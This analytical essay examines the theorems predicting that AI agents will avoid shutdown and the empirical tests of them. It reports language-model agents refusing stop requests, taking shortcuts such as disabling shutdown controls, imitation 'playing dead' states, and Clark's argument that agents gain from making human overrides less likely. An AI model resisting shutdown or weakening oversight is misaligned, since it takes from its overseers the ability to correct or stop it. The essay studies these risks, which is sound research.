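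The proof first merges states that behave identically, which doesn't change the time to shutdown. It then matches the remaining states across the two environments and shows that their transition probabilities are close. The expected time to shutdown depends on these probabilities, so a small enough change in them adds at most one step.

The theorem gives no general formula for δ, but the proof requires it to be less than half the smallest distance between any two states that behave differently. If two corridor positions in a building are 0.001 apart by this measure, δ must be below 0.0005. Checking this condition is also slow, since the worst-case time to compute the distances grows with roughly the fifth power of the number of states.

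The condition that safe states stand apart from all others rules out what Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead". They add a state that closely resembles shutdown, except that one action there earns a tiny reward and has a tiny chance of returning the agent to normal activity. If that chance is one in a thousand per step, the agent seems to be off for about a thousand steps and then resumes. The new environment can be arbitrarily close to the old one, yet nearly optimal policies never shut down (Theorem 5.10). But every transition that used to lead to shutdown now leads to the imitation, so no policy could reach the real shutdown state, and the agent can choose only whether to leave the imitation.

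Their second case covers a fixed policy, with language models as the main example. The state includes the model's internal representation of its input and facts about the world that the model can't see. The actions are the tokens it can produce. Gunter and colleagues assume that a small move in the representation changes the action probabilities by at most b times the size of the move. Safety is now the probability of eventually reaching a safe state, and the size of a change to the environment is

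½ × (number of states) × b × (total movement of the states) + (total change in transition probabilities)

Under Theorem 6.5, the probability of shutdown can jump up after an arbitrarily small change but can't jump down. For example, adding a minute chance of shutdown to every step can raise the probability to 1. For small enough changes, the fall in the probability per unit of change is less than

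(1/(1 − λ)) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × (number of safe states)

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix among states from which the agent may still reach shutdown. It is close to 1 when the agent tends to stay on for a long time.

If an agent has a 1% chance of shutting down at each step and there is one safe state, λ is 0.99 and the factor is 10,100. To guarantee that the probability of shutdown falls by no more than 10 percentage points, the change must be below about 0.00001. With 1,000 states and b = 1, that allows a total movement of about 0.00000002 across all the representations. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too weak for any realistic change. They also expect the representations of tests and real use to differ more in more capable models, which would increase the distance.

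The definition of safety is also narrow. An agent counts as safe if it eventually shuts down, even if it ignores requests to shut down and resists for a long time. The first case also requires the agent to pursue a known reward function nearly optimally, so it doesn't cover an agent that has learned the wrong goal.

Retargetability involves moving the reward to another outcome in a fixed environment, whereas Gunter and colleagues alter the environment slightly and keep the reward or the policy almost fixed. A goal swap is a very large change in their metric. Suppose one action leads to a dock and another to a delivery address, and the robot stays wherever it goes. With γ = 0.99 and c_T = γ, moving a reward of 1 from the dock to the address is a change of 0.99, and the largest possible distance is 1. Theorem 5.7 therefore can't show what the robot does after the swap.

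An agent can be robust to small changes without being retargetable. A robot that docks whatever its goal will keep docking after small changes to the building, but swapping its goal won't redirect it. Smoothness can even prevent retargeting. If b limits how fast a policy's action probabilities change with its goal code, then moving the code by a distance D changes the probability of any set of actions by at most bD/2. Suppose a robot told to dock chooses the docking action 90% of the time. For it to choose that action less than half the time when told to make a delivery, the delivery code must be more than 0.8/b away from the docking code.

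## How retargetable are trained networks when measured?

The published error bounds are too loose to show how a real network responds to a goal swap, so we need measurements. No published experiment appears to have tested the theorem's prediction directly, by swapping the goals of a goal-conditioned network and counting how many goals lead it to A and how many to B. The closest evidence on redirection comes from a network that solves mazes.

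### Redirecting a maze-solving network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to redirect a trained network by editing its internal activity. Turner, who proved the theorem with Tadepalli, supervised the project. Langosco and colleagues, who also trained the CoinRun agent that ignored its coin, had trained the network for 200 million steps on 100,000 random mazes. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. At each step it sees a picture of the maze and either moves in one of four directions or stays still. In training, it earned a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner.

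Moving the cheese is a simple test of whether the network can be redirected. Mini and colleagues examined 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, and in many of the others it headed for the corner. A model using three distances in the maze correctly predicted 82.4% of the agent's choices. The agent was less likely to go for cheese that was far from the corner or from the fork.

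Variety in training seems to matter too. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 of these networks, placing the cheese within a different size of block for each. The two networks with the smallest blocks (1×1 and 2×2) never pursued cheese outside the top-right corner region.

To find where the network represents the cheese, Mini and colleagues looked at a layer about halfway through the network. This layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. They placed the cheese in different squares of the same maze and identified, by eye, 11 channels whose high activations moved with it.

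They then replaced the activations in these 11 channels with values from a different maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the network's most likely move at the fork 40% of the time if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and 11% of the time if it was in the same place. The second figure would be zero if the channels carried only the position of the cheese, so they must carry other information too.

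Mini and colleagues changed only one of the layer's 32,768 activations. It was in channel 55, at the position matching the square they wanted the agent to visit, and they set it to 5.5. The agent often went to that part of the maze, even when there was real cheese elsewhere. At other times it ignored the edit, much as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

### How success varied across the maze

To measure this, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and targeted every open square in turn. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one shortest path to each square. If the path has t steps and the network makes the correct move at step i with probability pᵢ, then

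normalised path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t)

This is a geometric mean, which makes long and short paths comparable. A "retargetability heatmap" colours each square by this number.

On 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average of 0.647 over all open squares, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

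The 0.695 figure is the average probability of a correct move, not the rate at which the agent reaches its target. An agent that makes each correct move with probability 0.695 completes a 20-step path without a mistake 0.07% of the time. To do so more than half the time, it needs a probability of about 0.966 per step. But an agent can take a wrong turn and still arrive, so its success rate may be higher. The probability may also differ widely between squares. If it were 0.99 on half the squares and 0.40 on the other half, the average would still be 0.695, but the agent would complete a 20-step path without a mistake 82% of the time in the first half and almost never in the second.

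The real heatmaps were uneven, with the edits working best for squares near the path from the agent's starting point in the bottom-left corner to the top right. Success fell with distance from this path, partly because the unedited network already tends to go that way, though the edits raised the path probability at every distance. The researchers' web post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describes the one-activation edit as reliable for targets in the upper right and less reliable elsewhere. When they copied channel values from mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the agent still mostly went to the top right.

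Failed redirections tend to end in the top-right corner of the maze. If A is that corner and B is the rest of the maze, many failures end in A and reduce B's majority. If A is instead the bottom-right corner, the same failures end in B.

Mini and colleagues also measured how the network's activations in a maze changed when they opened a path to the extreme top right. Adding this change to the activations made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there.

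The experiment shows that a network can contain a compact representation of where its goal is, and that changing this representation can redirect the network without retraining. It doesn't give us a swap failure rate for a goal-conditioned policy, because the network trained on one kind of goal, cheese, and has no goal input separate from the picture. Editing channel 55 also bypasses the goal encoder, which is the part we are worried about.

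*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which summarises a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, later tested a network with four targets. Its agent was trained on a game in which it collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, and then a gem. When all four were freely available in separate arms of a maze, the agent still went for the blue key 93% of the time. Adding one constant to every activation in a layer could redirect it. At best, the agent then went for the green key 94% of the time, the red key 75% and the gem 50%. The gem result came from the earliest layer, and the same method reached only 3% in a later one.

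If we call the blue key A and the other three targets B, each of these redirections makes B at least as likely as A. But the researcher found the constants by trying many values, and could not easily predict which target each value would lead to. Someone who has to enter a goal before seeing the result would find the agent harder to redirect. Most of the results also come from a single saved version of one network.

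### Which goals do goal-conditioned agents reach?

*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (Dash, 2026) tested networks that do have a goal input. The networks received the agent's coordinates and those of a target square, and learned to move around small grids. Dash measured success for each target from every starting square. On an open eight-by-eight grid, the success rate averaged 44% over 20 training runs, but ranged from 26% to 67% across runs that differed only in their random seed.

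The tested policy was deterministic, so each failed run ended with the agent stuck in one square or moving in a loop. Across five versions of the experiment, Dash classified 7,760 pairs of training run and goal by where the agent ended up.

| Where the agent ended up | Share of cases | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| At the goal, from at least three quarters of squares | 17.4% | 94% |
| In one wrong square or loop, from at least half of squares | 54.1% | 7% |
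| Split between several places | 24.5% | 24% |
| Other mixtures | 4.0% | 55% |

In over half the cases, most failures led to the same wrong place. The goal would count for A if that place were a shutdown state, and for B otherwise. Dash did not mark any squares as shutdown, but we could count goals and failed swaps from a map like this.

The maps also show that testing a few goals isn't enough to tell how a network handles the rest. One network reached a certain target square from every start, but when the target was a diagonally adjacent square, it ended up elsewhere from most starts. The networks were small and trained for only 500 episodes, so longer training might remove many of the failures.

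Dash also found that goals likely to fail can be spotted with little computation, by counting the neighbouring squares from which the network would step onto the goal. If there are none, the agent can never reach the goal from another square. If at most half of the neighbouring squares lead onto the goal, success is usually poor. On the open grid, this rule caught 93% of the goals with a success rate below 25%, and 92% of the goals it flagged had a success rate that low. A laboratory could use the rule to find swaps worth checking, but it would still need to see where the failed runs end up.

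*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) reports the success rate for each goal in Craftax, a much richer game, with five training runs per method. The agents failed at many of the goals every time, but the success rates don't show whether they were still alive when they failed.

### Do agents avoid shutdown across many tasks?

The largest tests of shutdown across many tasks use language models. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents at work and asked a model to respond. It tested seven models on 150 coding tasks and developer sessions, using six wordings of the request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models could check whether the request came from an authorised operator.

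The models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of tasks, 1.4% on another and 3.6% on the third. The same model's rate could vary widely between sets. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply 0.9% of the time on one coding benchmark and 11.7% on another. The stated reason for failing to comply was putting the task first in 12% to 26% of cases, depending on the set. In a smaller experiment where Qwen had no means to check the request, it failed to comply 47.5% of the time on the second benchmark.

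A request to stop is like a dock goal for the delivery robot, because it asks for A. Non-compliance is therefore an error towards B. Such errors matter for safety, but they don't show whether most goals lead to B. To measure that, Biyani and colleagues would have needed tasks that favour shutting down and swapped versions that favour carrying on.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) varied the incentives instead. It gave ten models seven office and computing tasks, in eight versions each. Every task had an approved method and a tempting shortcut, such as disabling the controls that would shut down a training run. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 trials, or 5.1%, and two models accounted for two thirds of these cases. When the approved method could not work, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. So the models took shortcuts more often when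 doing so helped with the task, as one would expect of retargetable agents. But the tasks kept the same objectives throughout, so the experiment did not test the effect of swapping goals.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose at random between shorter and longer runs while still pursuing their goals effectively in runs of either length. If we call short runs A and long runs B, an agent that chose between them with equal probability would have a margin of zero for every goal, and neither set would have a majority. In an October 2026 update to the online summary *Towards shutdownable agents*, the researchers report that this behaviour carried over to unfamiliar settings. Their reinforcement learning agents pursued goals 11% or 17% more effectively than ordinary agents, depending on the training algorithm. If these results hold more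 widely, developers could train the tendency away, whatever the theorem implies about agents without such training.

### A test a laboratory could run

A direct test needs a goal-conditioned network and an environment where episodes can end with the agent switched off. The delivery robot example would work, and so would Krakovna and Kramar's shutdown setting if the network accepts general reward functions as goals.

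1. Choose A, B, the list of allowed goals and the n swaps before looking at how the trained network behaves. Use an optimal policy to check that the environment itself permits each redirection.
2. Run the network on each goal from a fixed set of starting states, and estimate the margin from how often it ends in A and in B. The goals with negative margins form O_A.
3. Pick a goal from O_A and one of the n swaps at random, and run the network on the swapped goal. The swap fails if the new goal is not on the list or its margin is not positive.
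4. After each success, look for collisions. Apply the reverse of every other swap to the new goal. Whenever this gives another goal in O_A, a second redirection leads to the same place.
5. Record the margin and the ending of every run, including the runs that missed their target.

We can combine failures and collisions in one score. Give a failed swap 0, and give a successful one 1/m if m redirections in total lead to the same goal. Each B-favouring goal that the swaps reach then contributes exactly 1 to the total (m redirections worth 1/m each), so

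|O_B| ≥ n × (average score) × |O_A|

The laboratory could also vary n. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that we can make goals that favour shutdown as rare as we like in Krakovna and Kramar's setting by adding places the agent can keep revisiting. If the measured share stays above the theorem's limit of 1/(n + 1) as the laboratory adds rooms, the network must be failing some of the swaps.

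### How many trials would it take?

With only 100 goals, step 2 already gives the margin of every goal, so the laboratory can look up the result of every swap without further runs. Sampling becomes necessary when the orbit is too large to test in full. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating δ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes

ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 738

independent swaps, or about 740. Checking only that B keeps its majority can take far fewer. At n = 9, δ has to be below 89%, and if five out of ten random swaps fail, that is already enough to conclude that it is (assuming no collisions).

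But the swaps have to be independent. Trying all nine swaps on each of 82 goals also gives 738 trials, but if the network tends to fail all or none of a goal's swaps, they provide only about as much information as 82 independent trials. The error could then be 0.15. Biyani and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by resampling whole tasks when they calculated their margins of error. The estimate also applies to only one network. Because Dash's training runs differed so much, a laboratory should repeat the test on several networks.

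If the policy is random, each goal needs repeated runs. Estimating one margin to within 0.2 takes about 185 runs, and estimating it to within 0.02 takes over 18,000, so goals with margins near zero take many runs to classify. Estimating an average over goals takes fewer runs than classifying each goal separately. If every run ends in A or B, 740 runs, each with a freshly drawn goal, are enough to estimate the overall chance of ending in B to within 0.05.

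Finding goals that favour A may take the most work. To find 740 of them, the laboratory must screen about 7,400 random goals if they make up 10% of the orbit, and about 740,000 if they make up 0.1%. The theorem implies that these goals are rare when n is large, so testing the swaps behind a stronger predicted majority takes more screening.

Screening also shows which option most goals lead to. If none of 1,000 random goals leads the network to choose A, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of all goals would. But a network that stays on regardless of its goal would give the same result. To rule this out, the laboratory has to include goals that require A and check that the network can carry them out.

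Starting with those goals also reduces the work of searching, but the laboratory should then add a random sample of the goals that require B, to find the ones that the network wrongly sends to A, and weight the two groups by their size. For the robot with nine failed deliveries, this would give the correct δ of 53% instead of the 10% found from the docks alone.

A language model could be tested with the same design as in the Pac-Man table. The instructions would assign 10, 5 and 0 points to three endings, one of which is the end of the model's own session, and the laboratory would try all six ways of assigning the points. A model might easily recognise such an artificial task as a test and behave differently. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were significantly less likely to recognise tests built from real developer conversations, so it would be better to build the three endings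 into ordinary work.

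## What if some goals are more likely than others?

Researchers can draw test goals at random, but users and designers choose goals for their own reasons. If the delivery robot's owner asks for docks much more often than for addresses, the robot may end most of its runs switched off, even though 90 of its 100 goals keep it on. The theorem counts each goal in an orbit once, however likely it is, so we need to know how unequal the goals' probabilities can be before B is no longer the more likely result.

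### How much inequality the majority tolerates

Let w(g) be the probability that someone gives the agent goal g. Within one orbit, let W_A be the total probability of the goals that favour A and W_B that of the goals that favour B. The most likely goal in the orbit has probability w_max, the least likely has w_min, and ρ is the first divided by the second. Then

W_B ≥ w_min × |O_B| ≥ w_min × n × |O_A| ≥ (n/ρ) × W_A

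The first step holds because every goal has probability at least w_min, and the second is the theorem. The third holds because w_min equals w_max/ρ and every goal has probability at most w_max. The bound therefore guarantees B a majority only when ρ is less than n. If a share δ of the required swaps fails and the rest lead to different goals, (1 − δ) × n replaces n.

Leaving out ties, at least n/(n + ρ) of the probability falls on goals that favour B.

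| n | ρ = 1 | ρ = 3 | ρ = 10 | ρ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 67% | 40% | 17% | 2% |
| 9 | 90% | 75% | 47% | 8% |
| 99 | 99% | 97% | 91% | 50% |

For the robot, n is 9. If each dock is three times as likely as each delivery, the goals that keep the robot on are three times as likely in total as those that switch it off. If each dock is nine times as likely, the two totals are equal, and if each is 20 times as likely, the docks have 69% of the probability. The robot matches the bound exactly in each case, so no better bound is possible from n and ρ alone.

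The weakness of ρ is that it depends on two extreme goals. Suppose customers request one address five times a day and another once a year. Then ρ is at least 1,825 and the bound guarantees B less than 1%. But if only one instruction in 20 names a dock, B's true share is 95%, because the popular addresses make up for the unpopular one. Averages give the exact ratio:

W_B/W_A = (|O_B|/|O_A|) × (average probability of a B-favouring goal / average probability of an A-favouring goal)

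B is sure to keep its majority as long as the average A-favouring goal is less than n times as likely as the average B-favouring one. In this case each dock gets 0.5% of the instructions and the average delivery gets about 1.1%.

Unequal goal probabilities can also produce a majority that the theorem doesn't explain. A robot with ten docks and ten deliveries has n = 1, yet it will stay on 95% of the time if 95% of its instructions are deliveries. That figure reflects how often customers request deliveries and doesn't show whether staying on serves most goals.

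The probabilities also change with the situation. During a fire alarm, nine in ten instructions might be to dock. Each dock would then be 81 times as likely as each delivery, and B's share would fall to 10%. To predict whether an agent will accept shutdown in an emergency, one should therefore use the goals that people give in emergencies, which may be rare in everyday logs.

### Inputs, codes or behaviours?

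So far we have counted goal inputs, but we could instead count distinct goal codes or distinct behaviours. The choice makes no difference for an optimal Pac-Man with endings worth 10, 5 and 0. His six possible inputs lead to three behaviours, with two inputs for each, so fruit leads by two to one either way.

The unit matters when some groups of inputs are larger than others. Suppose the robot's encoder gives each dock its own code, but the ten addresses in each of the nine districts share one code. The robot always takes a district's parcels to a single address in that district.

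| What we count | Favouring A | Favouring B |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inputs | 10 | 90 |
| Goal codes | 10 | 9 |
| Places where the robot ends up | 10 | 9 |
| Final power setting (off or on) | 1 | 1 |

All four rows describe the same network. Counting codes amounts to counting inputs with unequal weights. If every code gets a weight of 1 and its inputs share that weight equally, each dock has a weight of 1 and each delivery 1/10. So ρ is 10, and the bound n/ρ is 0.9, the ratio of nine codes to ten.

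Counting raw inputs is just as arbitrary. If the robot accepted typed sentences, its designers could teach it to recognize a thousand ways of requesting dock 4, and dock requests would then outnumber delivery requests. Once we know how often people give each input, the chance of ending in B is the same whether we calculate it from inputs or codes, because a code's probability is the sum of its inputs' probabilities. Codes are still useful for testing, because one set of runs from the same starting states covers every input that shares a code.

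### Dreamland and the size of the harmless set

Thorstad's Dreamland, the network of harmless states that replaces shutdown, shows how much can depend on the unit. Suppose the delivery robot has a Dreamland of 900 states instead of its ten docks, and still has 90 deliveries. If it accepts every state as a target, 900 goals send it into Dreamland and 90 keep it out. Similarly, an agent that assigns a separate value to each of the 990 outcomes, with every ordering equally likely, will enter Dreamland 91% of the time.

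An agent that sees the 900 states as alike assigns a single value to all of them. If that value is as likely to be the highest as any delivery's value, the agent enters Dreamland with probability 1/91, or about 1%. Adding another million such states would not raise this probability.

If we allow only goals that treat all of Dreamland alike, the theorem gives no majority in either direction. Swapping the value of one Dreamland state with that of a delivery makes Dreamland's values uneven, so the new goal isn't allowed. The remaining permutations only move values among the deliveries. The agent enters Dreamland under every goal in an orbit if Dreamland has the highest value, and under none if a delivery does.

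A defender of the theorems could still count the deliveries as separate goals, arguing that customers care which address gets the parcel, while nobody cares which sheep the robot counts in its dreams. This seems right, but it is a fact about what people want, and the theorem uses only the structure of the environment.

An encoder may well merge the Dreamland states. Each is one step from every other, so all of them except the entrance are equally far from any given point outside. Codes based on distance would therefore be nearly identical. The merger causes no failed swaps, because all 900 inputs still send the robot into Dreamland. But by counting codes, a tester would find one for entering and 90 for staying out, while by counting inputs they would find a ten-to-one majority for entering. To predict where the robot will usually go, they would have to find out how often people name a Dreamland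 state as the target.

### Could the agent easily have had another goal?

Thorstad's objection that permuted goals are motivationally inert is also about probabilities. He suggests that the theorems are most naturally read as claims about luck. An agent that values shutdown most could easily have had the same values in a different order, and most of those orders favour staying on. So if we train many such agents, we should expect many to avoid shutdown.

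He replies with an example in which he can either help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make him rob her, but he could not easily have had the swapped values, even with different parents and a different upbringing. He then adds two more options, blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. Most permutations of the four values now favour a crime, but this barely raises the chance that he will commit one.

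In the bound, n = 3, because six of the 24 permutations favour helping and 18 favour a crime. If the 18 criminal orderings have a total probability of one in a thousand, the average ordering that favours helping is about 3,000 times as likely as the average criminal one. Each further crime on the list raises n by one, but if the total probability of criminal orderings stays the same, this ratio grows in proportion to n and the larger n has no effect.

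In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad similarly objects to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training is equally likely to produce any goal consistent with it. An agent that has learned not to steal will probably leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if it has never seen one. The many other things it could do with the snake don't make this much less likely. He accepts that agents may get too little experience of shutdown requests in training, but argues that this is a separate concern that the theorem doesn't support.

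A goal-conditioned policy avoids this objection to the extent that people can enter its permuted goals as inputs. This reply is strong when there are only 100 target states, since one person could enter them all in an afternoon, but weak for general reward functions. If people entered a million new orderings of 100 rewards every second for a billion years, they would get through about 3 × 10^22 of the 10^158 possible orderings. Almost every goal in the orbit would still have a probability of practically zero, so ρ would be enormous and the bound would guarantee nothing.

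Even for target states, the reply answers only part of the objection, because people may never want to enter some of the goals they could enter. The remaining disagreement is about how often people enter each goal, which a company can check in its logs. For an agent with no goal input, the corresponding probabilities are those of different training outcomes, and estimating them would take many training runs.

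Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues for power-seeking without any distribution over goals, noting that the theorems describe tendencies across goals and establish nothing about any fixed agent. The argument is that people's ability to override an agent lowers its expected success at almost any goal, which gives it a reason to make overrides less likely. This assumes that the agent is capable, treats its goal as settled, and sees no benefit in being corrected, and that its goal doesn't depend on the welfare of the people who can override the agent.

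The direction of this incentive doesn't depend on n or ρ, but Clark concedes that we can't predict behaviour from the direction alone. The incentive may have no effect on a goal-conditioned policy trained with one fixed goal per episode, since such a policy has had no practice at anticipating a change of goal. Clark also discusses J. Dmitri Gallow's work on agents with randomly selected desires. Gallow found a bias towards choices that leave more choices open later, but concluded that we should not consider such an agent more likely than not to promote its own survival.

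### Turner's doubts about reward

Turner himself came to doubt the step from reward functions to goals, as he and Tadepalli mention in a footnote. In May 2023, he added a note to two of his earlier essays on the theorems for optimal policies. He still considered their narrow technical claims correct, but called the essays "practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that real policies are not optimal and that reward functions are not goals. He thought the later paper on retargetability made the same mistake to a lesser degree and had a chance of applying to realistic agents.

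If Turner is right, the share of reward functions that favour staying on may be a poor guide to the share of trained agents that do. Moving a reward from one state to another before training changes the updates the network receives, which could produce an agent with some third goal, or with habits that don't amount to a goal. A test on a goal-conditioned network avoids part of this problem because it records where the network goes under each input. The test can show how many swaps fail even if the network doesn't use its input as an objective to maximise, but it can't show which goals people will enter.

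### When power doesn't rank the options

The best case for the theorems is that every permutation of a goal is equally likely, so that ρ = 1. Tarsney assumes this, and also that no range of utility functions has zero probability and that the agent almost certainly values some outcomes more than others. Even under these assumptions, there may be no majority of goals that favors seeking power.

His example works with three or more outcomes. With four outcomes, one option lets the agent rule out one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The other option lets it raise one outcome of its choice to a probability of 1/2, leaving each of the rest at 1/6. The table shows the best expected utility that two kinds of agent can get from each option.

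| The agent's utilities | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for three outcomes, 0 for one | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1 for one outcome, 0 for three | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first kind of agent has only one bad outcome and mainly needs to avoid it. The second has only one good outcome, so it does best by making that outcome as likely as possible. Each row is a separate orbit of four goals. All four goals in the first orbit favour ruling out, and all four in the second favour raising. Neither option has a majority in both orbits, so there is no n to divide by ρ. To predict the choice, we would need to know how common each kind of agent is.

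When the theorem applies, the relative likelihood of different orbits doesn't matter. If goals that favour B are at least n/ρ times as likely as goals that favour A within every orbit, they are also at least n/ρ times as likely overall.

Another of Tarsney's examples shows that a slight bias toward some goals can reverse a result at n = 1. The first option gives outcomes X, Y and Z with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The second lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. By one of his definitions, the second option gives more power because it includes a relabelled copy of the first plus another lottery. But the agent prefers the first option when it values X above Y, and the second when it values Y more. The permutations split evenly between these two cases, so if agents that prefer X to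 Y are even slightly more common, most agents will choose the option that gives less power.

At the other extreme is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility never does better with a different option, so no goal favours A, and no weighting of the goals can give A a majority. Near-absolute power is preferable under almost every goal. Suppose an agent can go to dock 4 for certain, or take an option that lets it reach any of 100 targets, including dock 4, with probability 99% and is otherwise worthless. Only the goal of reaching dock 4 favours the first option, so n is 99. That goal would have to be more than 99 times as likely as the average of the others to reverse the majority.

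Tarsney therefore expects power to predict behaviour best for agents with a good chance of near-absolute control. It would predict much less in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet life. He doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and allows that their values might make them avoid power or use it well. He also points out that power in his sense need not be taken from anyone else. If everyone in a group would agree to whatever pizza toppings anyone else suggested, each would have absolute power over the pizza.

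A majority may also be the wrong threshold for concern. Tarsney says that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. With n = 9 and ρ = 100, the bound no longer guarantees a majority, but it still guarantees at least an 8% probability that the goal favours B.

A large n preserves the majority only if the additional goals have probability of their own. If the robot's designers add 900 addresses that nobody ever orders to, n rises from 9 to 99, but the robot is still just as likely to end up switched off.

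The advantage of a large n can also disappear if simpler goals are more likely. Suppose a goal's probability halves with every extra bit in its shortest description. We can describe a swapped goal by giving the original goal and then the number of the swap. To pick out one of n swaps takes about log₂ n bits, and the instructions for applying it take another c bits. Each swapped goal is then at least 1/(n × 2^c) times as likely as the original. The n swapped goals are all different, so we can add their probabilities, which gives

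W_B ≥ n × 1/(n × 2^c) × W_A = W_A/2^c

The n cancels, so the bound doesn't depend on the number of swaps. If c is 10, it guarantees B about a thousandth of A's probability. The true fraction may be much higher, because many swapped goals have shorter descriptions than the bound assumes. With target states, for example, "go to delivery 37" is hardly longer than "go to dock 4".
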